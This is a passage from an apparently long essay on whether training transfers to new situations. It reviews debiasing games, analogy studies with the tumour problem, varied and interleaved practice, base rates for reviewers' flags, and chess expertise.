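| Anchoring (relying too much on the first figure one sees) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Projection (assuming that others think and feel as one does) | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
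| Representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks) | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

The published statistics for confirmation bias imply that these numbers are the same kind of figure as the graduate students' gains in the study by Lehman and colleagues. If so, they can't be compared with Hedges' g, even though they look much larger than the other effects of teaching in this field. Morewedge and colleagues also had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test again. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, describe a later experiment in which people who watched a video unrelated to bias also had better scores after eight weeks, though they improved less than people who had played debiasing games.

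The comparison between the game and the video is sounder, because Morewedge and colleagues assigned people to them at random. At the final test, game players were less biased than video viewers on four of the six biases, and about equal on anchoring and representativeness. The video was better at teaching people to recognise biases and tell them apart, so people can become good at naming a bias and still commit it. In the first experiment, viewers scored 69 out of 100 on a test of this right after the lesson, compared with 59 for players.

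Morewedge and colleagues also tested whether the first game helped with kinds of problem it hadn't taught. Their test of confirmation bias used six formats, only three of which appeared in the game. After eight weeks, the improvement was 0.24 on the taught formats and 0.65 on the untaught ones, although the difference was not significant after adjusting for initial scores. This is encouraging, but the two papers disagree about which formats the game taught. Sellier and colleagues say it taught Wason's four-card task, while Morewedge and colleagues seem to list that task as untaught. Participants were also answering a questionnaire from the same researchers who had taught them about bias, so they had good reason to watch for it.

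### An unannounced decision about a race

Sellier and colleagues tested the first game under conditions closer to ordinary life. The business school HEC Paris offered its graduate students a free session that might improve their "managerial decision-making ability". Almost all volunteered, and each booked one session within a 20-day period. They played for 80 to 100 minutes in a computer lab.

In one of their regular courses, the students also had to solve a business case in which they led a car-racing team. They could enter a race, which would pay well if the engine survived, or withdraw at a large and certain cost. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on a cold morning in 1986. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines had failed, and seems inconclusive on its own. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, shows the temperatures at races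 without a failure. Students have to compare the two to see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold on race day, and those who want to race may stop at the first graph.

The course outline didn't mention the case, the teachers who gave it had no part in the game sessions, and nobody told the students that the two were connected. The lesson and the test also differed on several of Barnett and Ceci's dimensions. The game is about corporate fraud and the case is about motor racing. The students solved the case in a different room, some of them as long as 52 days after playing. The game does include exercises on testing an idea by looking for evidence against it. In one, which looks nothing like the racing case, a cake made with honey, margarine and brown flour has turned out well, and the player must find out whether the honey was responsible. The right test is to bake the cake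 again with sugar instead of honey and keep the other two ingredients.

Sellier and colleagues excluded 26 students who might have already known the case, which left 290. Of the 182 who had played the game before the case, 58.8 percent chose to race, compared with 72.2 percent of the 108 who had not yet played. The difference is statistically significant, and these figures give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 25 percentage points.

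The timetable determined who counted as trained, and students had chosen their own sessions. Keener or more careful students may have booked early, and they might have made better decisions anyway. The trained students did in fact score slightly higher on a short test of the tendency to question intuitive answers. But neither this score nor students' grades predicted their decision to race, and the effect of training remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for both. They also looked separately at students who had played within a few days of the case, before or after it, since these students should have been more alike:

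| Students | Number | Trained, chose to race | Untrained, chose to race |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 290 | 58.8% | 72.2% |
| Played within three days of the case | 94 | 48.0% | 72.7% |
| Played within two days | 75 | 48.0% | 76.0% |
| Played within one day | 50 | 50.0% | 85.7% |

If the result had arisen because better students booked early, the gap should have shrunk in these narrower groups, but it grew. That makes self-selection an unlikely explanation, though this comparison doesn't replace random assignment. The narrower groups are small and overlap, so the growth may be due to chance.

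### Why 29 percent became 19 percent

The abstract of the original article says that trained students were "29% less likely" to choose the inferior option, and the discussion repeats the figure. The publisher's current abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives 19 percent instead. The results in the article itself support the lower figure:

(72.2 − 58.8) / 72.2 = 0.186, or about 19 percent

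The correction changes only the summary, not the data or the statistical test. But copies of the article with the higher figure are still in circulation, and that figure makes the effect look 50% larger than it was.

Even the correct figure of 19 percent is easy to misread, because it is a relative reduction. Out of every 100 students, about 72 would race without training and 59 with it, so the training changes about 13 decisions, or one for every seven or eight people trained. Korteling and colleagues used 19 percent in their August 2021 review, so the correction probably dates from before then. However, they took it to mean that about 19 percent of the students had shown transfer, which they called too low to count as substantial.

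### Better judgment or more caution

Students also had to explain their decisions in writing, and two people who didn't know who had been trained counted the reasons. Trained students gave an average of 1.45 reasons for racing, compared with 2.07 for untrained students. They gave slightly more reasons against it, 1.23 compared with 1.08, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Sellier and colleagues conclude that training reduced the search for supporting evidence, but they concede that students may have thought of their reasons only after deciding.

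Another measurement makes this conclusion less certain. The researchers rated how much each student had considered temperature and found no difference between the trained and untrained groups. Temperature is the key to the case, so the game apparently didn't help more students discover why the engine would fail. It may just have made them less willing to take a risk.

Sellier and colleagues considered whether training had only made students more cautious. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, but the effect of training remained just significant (p = 0.047) after adjusting for confidence. This is a weak test, because a cautious person can be very confident about withdrawing from a race. A second case, in which the engine was safe and racing was the right choice, would have been more informative. If trained students had withdrawn more often in that case too, the training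 would have made them more cautious without improving their judgment.

### What the reviews of debiasing found

Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that either retested people at least two weeks after debiasing or measured its effect on realistic behaviour outside the training. Of 52 articles, only 12 qualified. Eleven of these tested games or videos, most aimed at the same few biases. The games usually reduced bias for 8 to 12 weeks and mostly did better than the videos. Only Sellier and colleagues tested transfer to realistic behaviour without the participants' knowledge.

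Korteling and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence that debiasing substantially improves real decisions, which is fair. They go further and suggest that people may have learned only a "trick", such as looking for evidence against a hypothesis, while their underlying way of thinking stays the same. If training reached the cause of biased thinking, they argue, researchers should have found transfer more widely. But by their own count, only one study had looked for it properly, and that study found some. A trick that people learn from a story about fraud and then use on a racing decision would also be valuable, even if their underlying way of thinking stayed the same.

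*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers far more studies because it also includes tests given during or soon after a course. It includes 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. In the 41 studies that measured how often people committed a bias, training had an average benefit of g = 0.26 (95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39), which means the average trained student was less biased than about 60 percent of the comparison group. The effect is close to the 0.30 that Abrami and colleagues found for general critical-thinking courses.

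All 54 trials had an unclear or high "risk of bias". Here the phrase refers to weaknesses in the research, such as missing data or poor concealment of who was in which group, not to the biases students were learning about. Swaryandini and colleagues also saw some signs of publication bias, so the true benefit may be smaller than 0.26. They leave open whether the benefit extends beyond the classroom. They found the representativeness bias particularly hard to reduce, although it showed the largest improvements in the experiments by Morewedge and colleagues. Those experiments had no untrained group, which may explain part of the difference.

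### Ten biases in three hours

The University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), a statement about the review by Swaryandini and colleagues, reports that training students on a range of biases helped most. But a broad course can leave little time for each bias. In *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* (2015), Aczel, Bago and colleagues taught Hungarian university students about ten biases in a single three-hour session. These included the sunk cost fallacy, which is continuing with something because you have already spent money on it, and insensitivity to sample size, which is close to the error Fong and colleagues tried to correct with gumballs.

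For some of the biases, students heard only a description, an example and a way to avoid the error. For the others, they first compared stories that looked different but contained the same error, and worked out what the stories had in common. Comparing cases can help people learn a general principle. The students then recalled times they had made the error themselves and planned what to do next time. One group of 50 learned six biases from descriptions and four from comparisons, and another group of 50 did the reverse. Another 54 students had no training.

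Four weeks later, Aczel and colleagues tested nine of the ten biases. Training made no significant difference to framing, anchoring, sunk cost, outcome bias or overconfidence. The only improvement was in the combined score for four statistical errors, where students who had compared cases did better than untrained students, but not significantly better than students who had heard only the descriptions. Even this improvement could easily be due to chance. Aczel and colleagues made six main comparisons, and if training had no effect, six independent comparisons would have about a 26 percent chance of producing at least one significant result. But the test had only one question per bias, so it could also have missed real improvements.

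Aczel and colleagues asked students whether they had made any everyday decision differently because of the course. Fifty-eight percent of those who had compared cases of the statistical errors said yes, as did 32 percent of those who had heard only descriptions. These answers are hard to interpret because students who have spent part of an afternoon planning to use a technique may remember using it more often than they did.

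### Judging who wrote a text

Lessons in checking the credibility of sources teach a more definite procedure. In lateral reading, which researchers developed by watching professional fact-checkers, a reader leaves an unfamiliar web page and looks up its author or publisher on other sites. This procedure replaces a general resolution to be less gullible, and people can use it whenever they visit an unfamiliar website.

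*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of such lessons, with 17,120 participants. The average benefit was g = 0.42, or 0.36 after correcting for publication bias. Lateral reading had the largest benefit, at 0.55, compared with 0.35 to 0.42 for older methods such as teaching students to question documents as historians do.

The size of the benefit depended on what the test measured:

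| What the test measured | Average benefit (g) |
|---|---|
| Knowledge about sources | 0.52 |
| How people searched for information | 0.51 |
| Reasoning about sources | 0.42 |
| Judging whether a source is credible | 0.29 |

The lessons improve judgment least, although that is what they are meant to improve. As with the debiasing video, people learn the theory more easily than they learn to judge well. Participants can also easily tell what many of these tests are for. In one, they rated the credibility of six sources, three trustworthy and three not, so nobody had to realise that credibility was the issue.

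The results also varied widely. Fendt and colleagues estimate that 95 percent of effects in comparable new studies would lie between −0.33 and 1.17. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one in seven would be below zero. A school that buys a course based on the average effect may get one that does nothing, so it should test its own pupils.

### What one positive field study can support

The racing study can be put on the same scale as the reviews. The odds of racing were 0.588/0.412, or 1.43, among trained students and 0.722/0.278, or 2.60, among untrained ones. The ratio of the two is 0.55, and a standard formula converts it into an effect size:

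d = −ln(0.55) × √3 / π = 0.33

This effect is close to the average of 0.26 that Swaryandini and colleagues found, even though nobody had warned the students that bias was at issue. But the confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.6, so the true effect could be negligible or larger than that of most courses.

The result is good evidence against the claim that debiasing never works without a reminder, but much weaker evidence about how well it usually works. Sellier and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, and they tested only one bias with one decision. They call the study a field experiment, but the decision was part of a classroom exercise in which no student could lose money. Experienced managers with their careers at stake might respond differently.

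How long the effect lasts is also uncertain. Among the 57 students who had played the game 43 to 52 days before the case, 63.2 percent chose to race, compared with 56.8 percent of those who had played more recently. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups. But the 57 students did not differ significantly from the untrained students either, since the gap of 9 points has a confidence interval of about −6 to 24.

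A better test would assign people to the training at random, include some decisions where going ahead is correct, and follow them for at least a year, the period that Korteling and colleagues recommend. Until someone runs it, an employer could reasonably include a game like this in a course for reviewers, since it takes less than two hours. It would be a poor substitute for other safeguards, because if reviewers behaved exactly like these students, they would still approve 59 of every 100 faulty plans after training, compared with 72 without it.

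## How the choice of examples limits what is learned

The debiasing game used problems as different as corporate fraud and baking to teach people to look for contrary evidence, which may be one reason its lesson carried over to a decision about a car race. The reviewer's forty plans, by contrast, all involve software and erased files as well as the same fault, so they don't show which of these features matters.

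Learners can build a schema by comparing cases. They match the parts that play the same role in each case, keep what the cases have in common and drop the rest. Suppose one plan erases a firm's payroll files before anyone has tested the new payroll program, and another erases its stock records before anyone has tested the new stock program. The learner drops payroll and stock, which differ, and keeps "someone erases the old files before testing the new program".

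Now suppose the second plan is about a shop that gives up its lease before the new building has passed its fire inspection. A file is nothing like a lease, so the learner can match them only by describing both more generally, as the old arrangement. The schema becomes "someone gives up the old arrangement before knowing that the new one works", which also fits the hospital plan. This one plan about a lease can remove erased files from the schema, while thirty-eight more software plans would leave them in because every one of those plans has erased files.

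This account is simplified, since a reviewer who understands why the erasure matters may see that files are incidental without being shown a lease example. Comparison is also not the only way to form a schema. Novick and Holyoak (1991) discuss the proposal that people form one when they successfully use an old problem to solve a new one. But a reviewer who solves only software problems would still have only software examples to generalise from.

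### Two stories instead of one

In 1983 Gick and Holyoak tested whether two cases work better than one. Some people read two stories with the same solution as the tumour problem, one about the general who divides an army and the other about a fire chief who puts out a blaze by having a circle of firefighters throw many buckets of water at once. They were told the study was about story comprehension, and they summarised both stories and described how the two were alike. They then tried the tumour problem, first without a hint and then with one.

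People who had read two matching stories found the converging-rays solution significantly more often than people who had read one, both before the hint and overall. Gick and Holyoak also graded the descriptions of what the stories had in common. A good description covered the main parts of the solution, which are that the forces are small, come from several directions and arrive together. People who wrote better descriptions were more likely to solve the tumour problem, with or without the hint. This doesn't prove that the schema produced the solution, because these people may also be better at solving puzzles.

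Everyone who read two matching stories had also compared them, so the benefit could have come from either the extra story or the comparison. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, separated the two in an experiment with 77 students:

| What people read and did | Solved it before a hint | Solved it in total |
|---|---|---|
| Two matching stories, compared | 47% | 68% |
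| Two matching stories, summarised only | 16% | 74% |
| One matching and one unrelated story, compared | 16% | 53% |
| One matching and one unrelated story, summarised only | 25% | 30% |

Without the comparison, a second matching story did not increase spontaneous transfer. After the hint, the two groups with two matching stories did about equally well, so the comparison seems to have helped people notice that the stories were relevant rather than apply them. The groups were small, though: 47 percent was nine people, and 16 percent was three. Other experiments suggest the same, and Gentner and colleagues concluded in 2009 that comparing examples during learning is the best-established way to promote transfer based on deep structure.

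### A week later, in another room

These students tried the tumour problem immediately after the stories. In their next experiment, Catrambone and Holyoak first had people spend about half an hour on a questionnaire for an unrelated study. Some then got the problem straight away, and others got it a week later in a different room. The benefit of comparing the stories disappeared. Before getting a hint, 11 percent of those who had compared them solved the problem after half an hour and 7 percent after a week, while about 10 percent of people solve it without any story.

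After half an hour, 65 percent of people had solved the problem once they got the hint, so most still remembered enough to use the stories. After a week, 42 percent had solved it once they got the hint. Unprompted success was already low after half an hour, so Catrambone and Holyoak concluded that the main obstacle was the change of context rather than the passing of time.

They also looked at what students had written when comparing the stories. Many had listed features irrelevant to the solution, such as a hero who saved the day. Both stories do have a hero, so the students had followed their instructions. Similarly, a reviewer comparing two software plans could answer, correctly but unhelpfully, that both have an impatient manager.

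In the fourth experiment, some students therefore got more specific questions, such as why it mattered that the soldiers, or the water, all arrived at the same time. They then studied model answers and worked on a third problem with the same solution, about an aquarium. Before seeing the model answers, 86 percent of these students mentioned small forces or surrounding the target, compared with 26 percent of students who had more general questions. Before getting a hint, 36 percent of the students with specific questions solved the tumour problem, compared with 10 percent of those with general questions.

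Much of this gain depended on the wording of the tumour problem. One version included a cue to the solution, that the rays had to reach the tumour "all at once". With that wording, 53 percent of the students who had the pointed questions and the aquarium problem solved the tumour problem unprompted, compared with 18 percent with the ordinary wording.

The final experiment combined the pointed questions, a third example and the helpful wording. A week later, after 15 minutes on another task, 17 of 23 students (74 percent, with a confidence interval of roughly 54 to 87 percent) solved the problem without a hint. In the earlier experiments, between 6 and 23 percent did so after a week.

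This is the most encouraging result in the research on the tumour problem. But the study had no group without stories, and it changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered. Needham and Begg (1991) object that people in these experiments spent about an hour on three similar problems and may have guessed that the fourth would be like them. Such a guess is more plausible when all four came in one session than when a week separated them. Needham and Begg also find the transfer surprisingly low after so much help.

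A trainer can easily copy the pointed questions by having the reviewer answer, for each pair of plans, what people can no longer go back to after each step and when they will find out whether the new arrangement works. The helpful wording is harder to copy, because nobody will rewrite the hospital plan to make its fault easier to see.

### Varied examples

Adding a lease to the software plans makes the examples more varied. In *How variability shapes learning and generalization*, Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022) review more than 150 studies, on subjects from language to face recognition. They argue that researchers in many fields have rediscovered, under different names, the principle that variety makes learning harder at first but leads to more general and robust performance later. If they are right, a trainer who judges a course by how quickly reviewers master the examples will tend to choose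 examples that are too similar.

Researchers disagree about why variety helps. The usual explanation is that learners form a more general schema. Gorman and Goldstone (2022), in *An instance-based model account of the benefits of varied practice*, point out that much of this research neglected a simpler explanation, which is that varied practice may include something more similar to the test. Suppose one person practises throwing a ball 2 metres, and another practises at 2, 4 and 6 metres. If both are tested at 5 metres, the second person's closest practice distance differs from the test by 1 metre, and the first person's by 3 metres. The second person could do better without having learned anything general about throwing.

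If varied examples teach the reviewer a schema, examples about a few leases and factory moves should help with any plan that contains the fault. If they only widen the range of familiar cases, they will help only with plans that resemble leases and factory moves, and the trainer will have to guess what future plans will look like.

Variety may also matter less when someone states the principle. In *Retrieval Practice vs. Worked Examples*, Nebel describes two experiments by Cao and Carvalho (2026) in which people learned the rules of an invented language and an invented arithmetic. They practised each rule on ten items, either all different or all the same, answering questions with feedback for some rules and studying worked examples for others. They then solved new problems. When people had learned the rules beforehand, answering questions worked better than studying examples, whether or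 not the items varied. When they had to work out the rules themselves, answering questions was worse than studying examples if the same item was repeated, but not if the items varied. So a trainer who gives reviewers forty plans and no explanation depends heavily on the plans being varied. But the final problems came after only a short break and used the same rules in the same format, so the experiments tested near transfer at most.

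### Mixed practice and near misses

The order of examples matters as well as their content. In blocked practice, a learner sees all the examples of one category before moving on to the next, while interleaved practice mixes the categories. Kornell and Bjork (2008) showed people six landscapes by each of twelve artists, grouping the paintings by artist for half the artists and mixing them for the other half. When shown new paintings, people were better at recognising the styles of the artists whose work had been mixed.

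Brunmair and Richter (2019), in *Similarity matters*, combined 59 papers on interleaving, with 8,466 participants. The average benefit was g = 0.42 (95 percent confidence interval 0.34 to 0.50), or 0.29 after a correction for publication bias. It varied a great deal with the material:

| Material | Benefit of mixing (g) |
|---|---|
| Paintings | 0.67 |
| Photographs | 0.35 |
| Mathematical tasks | 0.34 |
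| Explanatory texts | not significant |
| Words | −0.39 |

Mixing categories made learning worse when the materials were words. In one of these studies, people had to discover what unlike things had in common, for example that they can all fly or all live underground. Brunmair and Richter favour the explanation that learners mostly compare each item with the one just before it. On this account, learners notice differences when neighbouring items come from different categories and similarities when they come from the same one. Mixing therefore helps most when the categories look alike and the learner has to tell them apart, as with two artists who both paint misty rivers. Blocking, or showing one category at a time, works better when the members of a category look so different that the main difficulty is finding what they share.

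Two physics studies show that the average effect of mixing problems is an unreliable guide to any one course. In *Shuffling homework problems helps college students learn introductory physics* (2021), students who had done mixed homework did better on two surprise exams than those who had done blocked homework, with median improvements of 50 and 125 percent. But in *Interleaved practice in physics benefits from collaboration*, Danzglock, Berger and Hänze taught 376 secondary-school students about charged particles in electric and magnetic fields, and mixing made no overall difference straight after practice. Eight weeks later, its overall effect was negative. Students who practised mixed problems with others learned the most, perhaps because they could share the extra effort.

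Learners can't easily judge whether mixing is working. The Association for Psychological Science's *Mix It Up* reports a classroom study by Sana and Yan in which students scored 55 percent on mixed weekly quizzes and 59 percent on blocked ones. On the final test, they scored 63 percent on questions from the mixed quizzes, 54 percent on questions from the blocked ones, and 47 percent on material that had not appeared in a quiz.

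Irreversibility seems closer to the words than to the paintings, because flawed plans about a lease, a payroll file and a medicine supplier share almost nothing except the fault. This suggests showing reviewers several flawed plans on different subjects in a row, so that they can find what the plans have in common. Nobody appears to have tested this with plans, though.

Reviewers who have learned a concept also need to learn where it stops applying. A near miss is a counterexample that closely resembles a true case but lacks the deciding feature. For the payroll plan, a near miss would be a plan that erases the same files a week after staff have finished testing the new program. A reviewer who has seen only flawed plans could judge them all correctly by objecting to every deletion. The near miss shows that the problem is the order of the steps. But because both plans are about files, it doesn't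 teach reviewers to apply the concept to other subjects, so a course needs both near misses and examples from elsewhere, such as leases.

Brunmair and Richter's results give some indirect support for using near misses. Mixing helped more when the categories were more alike, and a flawed plan and its near miss are very alike. In studies that varied the timing, the benefit of mixing was 0.73 when items followed each other immediately and a non-significant 0.22 when there was a gap between them. If the same applies to plans, a trainer should show the near miss right beside the flawed plan, not in a later lesson.

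### Trying before being told

A trainer can also let reviewers attempt a problem before explaining the concept. The reviewers might spend half an hour looking for what is wrong with three plans, usually without success, before the trainer explains irreversibility. The attempt is meant to make them notice the details the explanation will cover and to show them what they don't know.

A meta-analysis of 53 studies compared having students try problems before the explanation with the usual order, in which the explanation comes first. Students who tried first did better on tests of understanding and transfer (g = 0.36, 95 percent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51), but no better at carrying out procedures (g = −0.03). The advantage was larger when teachers built the explanation on the students' own failed solutions.

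The 0.36 estimate may be unreliable. The reviewers looked only at papers that cited a few articles by a leading proponent of the method. About half of the comparisons used whole classes without random assignment, so the classes often differed in more than the order of teaching. Correcting for publication bias raised the estimate to 0.87, but such a correction normally lowers an effect, so the 0.87 is hard to trust.

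Trying first also failed for some learners and subjects. Children in the second to fifth grades did better when the explanation came first. So did people learning general skills, such as changing only one thing at a time in an experiment. Most of the evidence for trying first comes from mathematics. A concept meant to apply to software, leases and hospitals may be more like these general skills, in which case the trainer should explain it first.

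### Learning the new task as the test

The practice of trying first grew out of a broader proposal about transfer. In 1999, John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz argued that most experiments measure transfer in the wrong way. In these experiments, people must solve a new problem alone, on the first attempt, using only what they already know. They called this "sequestered problem solving". They proposed measuring how well earlier learning prepares people to learn a new task when they can look things up, ask questions and revise their first ideas. They called this "preparation for future learning".

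Schwartz, Bransford and Sears (2005), in *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, describe an experiment by Kay Burgess in which fifth-graders and college students wrote plans to increase the number of bald eagles in their state, a subject neither group had studied. The college students wrote better sentences, but both groups' plans were useless. By the usual measure, the college students' extra years of education had not transferred.

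Burgess then asked both groups what they would need to know to make a better plan. The fifth-graders asked about single facts, such as what eagles eat and how big they are. The college students asked what kinds of ecosystem support eagles, whether other animals would have to recover too, and what had caused the decline. The college students' questions are more likely to lead to a workable plan.

In later workshops, school principals tried the same task. Their first plans were mostly unworkable too. Some proposed raising young eagles in zoo-like surroundings and releasing them, which overlooks that eagles imprint on humans. But the principals didn't trust their ideas. They began looking for information online, and thought about who might know more and how to win local support. Schwartz and colleagues count this caution as a valuable form of transfer.

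The eagle experiment illustrates the proposal better than it supports it. College students are older than fifth-graders, and colleges select them, so their better questions may have little to do with what they were taught. Burgess also measured the quality of the questions rather than learning, and nobody checked whether the people who asked better questions produced a workable plan sooner.

A more basic objection to widening the definition of transfer is that it becomes hard to say what failure would look like if a useless plan, a sensible question and a cautious attitude can all be signs of transfer. As Schwartz and colleagues note, Detterman defined transfer by how far people repeat an old behaviour in a new situation, so asking a good question about eagles would not count. His difficulty with a wider definition is understandable even if one doesn't accept his own.

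A stricter experiment would avoid this by randomly assigning reviewers to a lesson on irreversibility or an equally long lesson on something else, then giving all of them the hospital plan, the suppliers' contracts, a telephone and two hours. If more of the reviewers taught about irreversibility discovered that the old supplier would close its production line, the lesson must have helped them learn about the hospital. Singley and Anderson measured transfer between text editors in a similar way, by how much less practice people needed.

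This test is more realistic for reviewers, because they can usually ask questions at work. It is also lenient, because learning takes time and honest answers, and a reviewer needs to understand the plan before approving it.

### Three jars and one formula

The principals' proposal to raise eagles in captivity is an example of negative transfer, since it applied a method that works for some animals to eagles, for which it doesn't work. The classic demonstration is a set of arithmetic puzzles that Abraham Luchins published in 1942. A person has three jars of known size and unlimited water, and has to measure out an exact amount. In the first puzzle below, the solution is to fill jar B with 127 units, fill jar A from it, which leaves 106, and then fill jar C from it twice, which leaves 100.

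| Puzzle | Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Amount wanted | B − A − 2C | Shorter way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | none |
| Practice | 14 | 163 | 25 | 99 | 99 | none |
| Test | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C = 20 |
| Test | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 (wrong) | A − C = 25 |

After solving several practice puzzles with the same long formula, most people kept using it when a single subtraction would have worked. On puzzles where the formula gives the wrong amount, many found no solution. People who had not practised the formula usually saw the short solution at once.

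The practice puzzles taught a correct method, but they did harm because they all had the same solution, so people stopped examining the jars. In later experiments, school-age children practised jar problems that shared a general solution but required either one procedure or several. Those who had practised several procedures were more likely to solve new problems that needed an unfamiliar one.

Forty software plans could have the same effect, because looking for something to delete works on all of them. The error is easier to notice with the jars than with the plans, though, because anyone who ends up with 42 units instead of 25 knows immediately that something is wrong.

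### When flawed plans are rare

Teaching sets also differ from real work in how often plans are flawed. Trainers include plenty of flawed plans because reviewers can't learn to spot a fault they hardly ever see, but such plans may be rare in real work. This difference would matter even if every reviewer had learned exactly the right concept.

Take a reviewer who catches 80 percent of flawed plans and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones. Half of the teaching plans are flawed, but only 2 percent of real plans are. All of these figures are invented. For 1,000 plans of each kind, they give:

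| | Teaching plans | Real plans |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans | 500 | 20 |
| Sound plans | 500 | 980 |
| Flawed plans that the reviewer flags | 400 | 16 |
| Sound plans that the reviewer flags | 50 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 400 / 450 = 89% | 16 / 114 = 14% |

The reviewer is exactly as skilled in both columns. In the course, nearly nine flags in ten were right, and at work six out of seven are wrong. In general, if p is the share of plans that are flawed, h the share of flawed plans that the reviewer catches and f the share of sound plans that the reviewer wrongly flags:

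share of flags that are right = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

When flawed plans are rare, f, the share of sound plans that the reviewer flags, matters far more than it seemed to in the course. If 2 percent of plans are flawed, f would have to fall from 10 percent to about 1.6 percent for half of the flags to be right. Teaching a concept can raise f instead. Wrong objections rose from 10 to 16 percent on three of the problems that Fong and colleagues used, and if f rose by the same amount, only 9 percent of flags would be right.

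A reviewer who still expects to be right nine times in ten will reject many good plans, and colleagues who see six wrong flags out of seven may start to ignore all of them, including the 16 that matter. A low share of correct flags is tolerable if a flag only prompts a closer look. The employer would then investigate 114 plans to find 16 flawed ones, about seven for each, which is worthwhile if an investigation takes an hour and a flawed plan could leave a hospital without medicine. Near misses should help lower f, since they are sound plans that look flawed. The trainer can also end the course with a long run of ordinary plans, nearly all sound, so that reviewers learn how often they are wrong before anyone relies on their flags.

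## How far expert judgment reaches beyond familiar cases

An experienced doctor or fire officer may have dealt with thousands of cases, far more than forty teaching plans, and learned how most of them turned out. Research on experts suggests that their judgment still depends heavily on having met similar cases before, although they keep some of it when the cases change. If experience gave people good judgment about any problem in their field, an employer could hire experienced reviewers and worry less about the choice of examples.

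### Sixteen pieces in five seconds

Much of this research began with chess, where ratings calculated from wins and losses measure each player's strength precisely. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, but the right moves occurred to them, while weaker players spent their time analysing bad ones.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, studied what masters see on the board. They showed positions to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to set up the pieces from memory. Some positions came from real games, and others had the same pieces on random squares. The table gives the average number of pieces each player placed correctly. The figures for random boards are estimates that Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function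 of skill*, read from the published graph.

| Player | Middle of a real game (24–26 pieces) | End of a real game (12–15 pieces) | Random board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Strong amateur | 8 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Beginner | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Chase and Simon's explanation was that everyone, including masters, can hold only about five items in mind at once. A beginner remembers each piece as a separate item, while a master remembers chunks, familiar groups of four or five pieces, which random placement breaks up. Masters may know 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns, and recognising one also brings a good move to mind, so they don't have to work it out.

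The master's recall varied even among positions from real games. Some of the first positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and the master complained that these made no sense. On calmer positions from master games, the master's score rose from 62 to 81 percent.

Three players is a very small sample, and textbooks have made too much of the result on random boards. Gobet and Simon collected thirteen such experiments, and in twelve of them the strongest players did better than the weakest on random boards. Players rated 400 points higher recalled about one more piece on a random board, compared with five more on a real one. So about four fifths of the experts' advantage depended on familiar arrangements. The rest probably arises because someone who knows thousands of patterns will find a few by chance even on a shuffled board, as a computer simulation also did. In *Experts' memory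 superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) found a similar advantage on scrambled material in other fields, including music and programming. Across 28 groups of participants, expertise correlated with memory for this material at 0.41, or 0.29 after correcting for publication bias.

Stored patterns may not be the whole explanation. Lane and Chang, in *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience*, argue that stronger players also have better conceptual knowledge, which helps them remember positions. If they are right, teaching players a concept could help them in ways that playing more games does not. Researchers have since tried teaching grandmasters concepts taken from the chess program AlphaZero.

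### Outside the player's own opening

If experts judge by recognising patterns, they should do worse where they have stored few patterns, even within their own field. Chess is a good test of this because players specialise in particular openings (the first moves of a game), and each opening leads to its own typical positions.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, recruited chess players, from candidate masters to grandmasters, who specialised in one of two openings. Both groups memorised positions and solved problems from both openings. According to Gobet, Johnston and colleagues (2014), in *No level up!*, every player but one did best on positions from their own opening, and performance outside it was one standard deviation lower on average. Each opening was familiar to one group and unfamiliar to the other, so the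 gap can't be explained by one set of positions being harder.

One standard deviation is a large difference in chess skill. If it equals 200 rating points, the figure Arpad Elo designed the rating scale around, a player one standard deviation stronger than an opponent should score about 76 percent in their games.

In their own opening, the players also examined fewer moves and followed each one further than they did in unfamiliar positions. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the search for general problem-solving strategies to teach future experts "is unlikely to be successful". That goes further than their data, since they didn't try to teach anyone a strategy. A grandmaster who drops one standard deviation is also still far better than an amateur. In this experiment, problem-solving performance declined fairly gradually outside the players' experience, whereas the theory of stored patterns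 seems to predict a sharp drop. Gobet and colleagues cite studies in medicine, political science and experimental design in which experts fell back on general methods when their specific knowledge ran out, and kept part of their advantage.

Familiar patterns can do more harm when they only partly fit the problem. In *Inflexibility of experts--reality or myth?*, chess players tried to solve problems that had a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. The familiar solution stopped even experts from finding the better one, and reduced their performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. Luchins's water-jar problems produce the same effect, although the best chess players were the least susceptible to it. Similarly, a reviewer might find a small, familiar fault in a plan, such as a file deleted too early, and stop looking before finding a large, unfamiliar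 one.

### From one patient to the next

Doctors also lose some of their skill outside their own specialty, according to research that Sala and colleagues cite. Even within it, their performance varies a great deal from case to case. In *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka had experienced doctors work through simulated cases and found that success on one case did little to predict success on another. Medical educators call this case specificity. In such studies, the correlation between scores on two cases is typically about 0.1 to 0.3.

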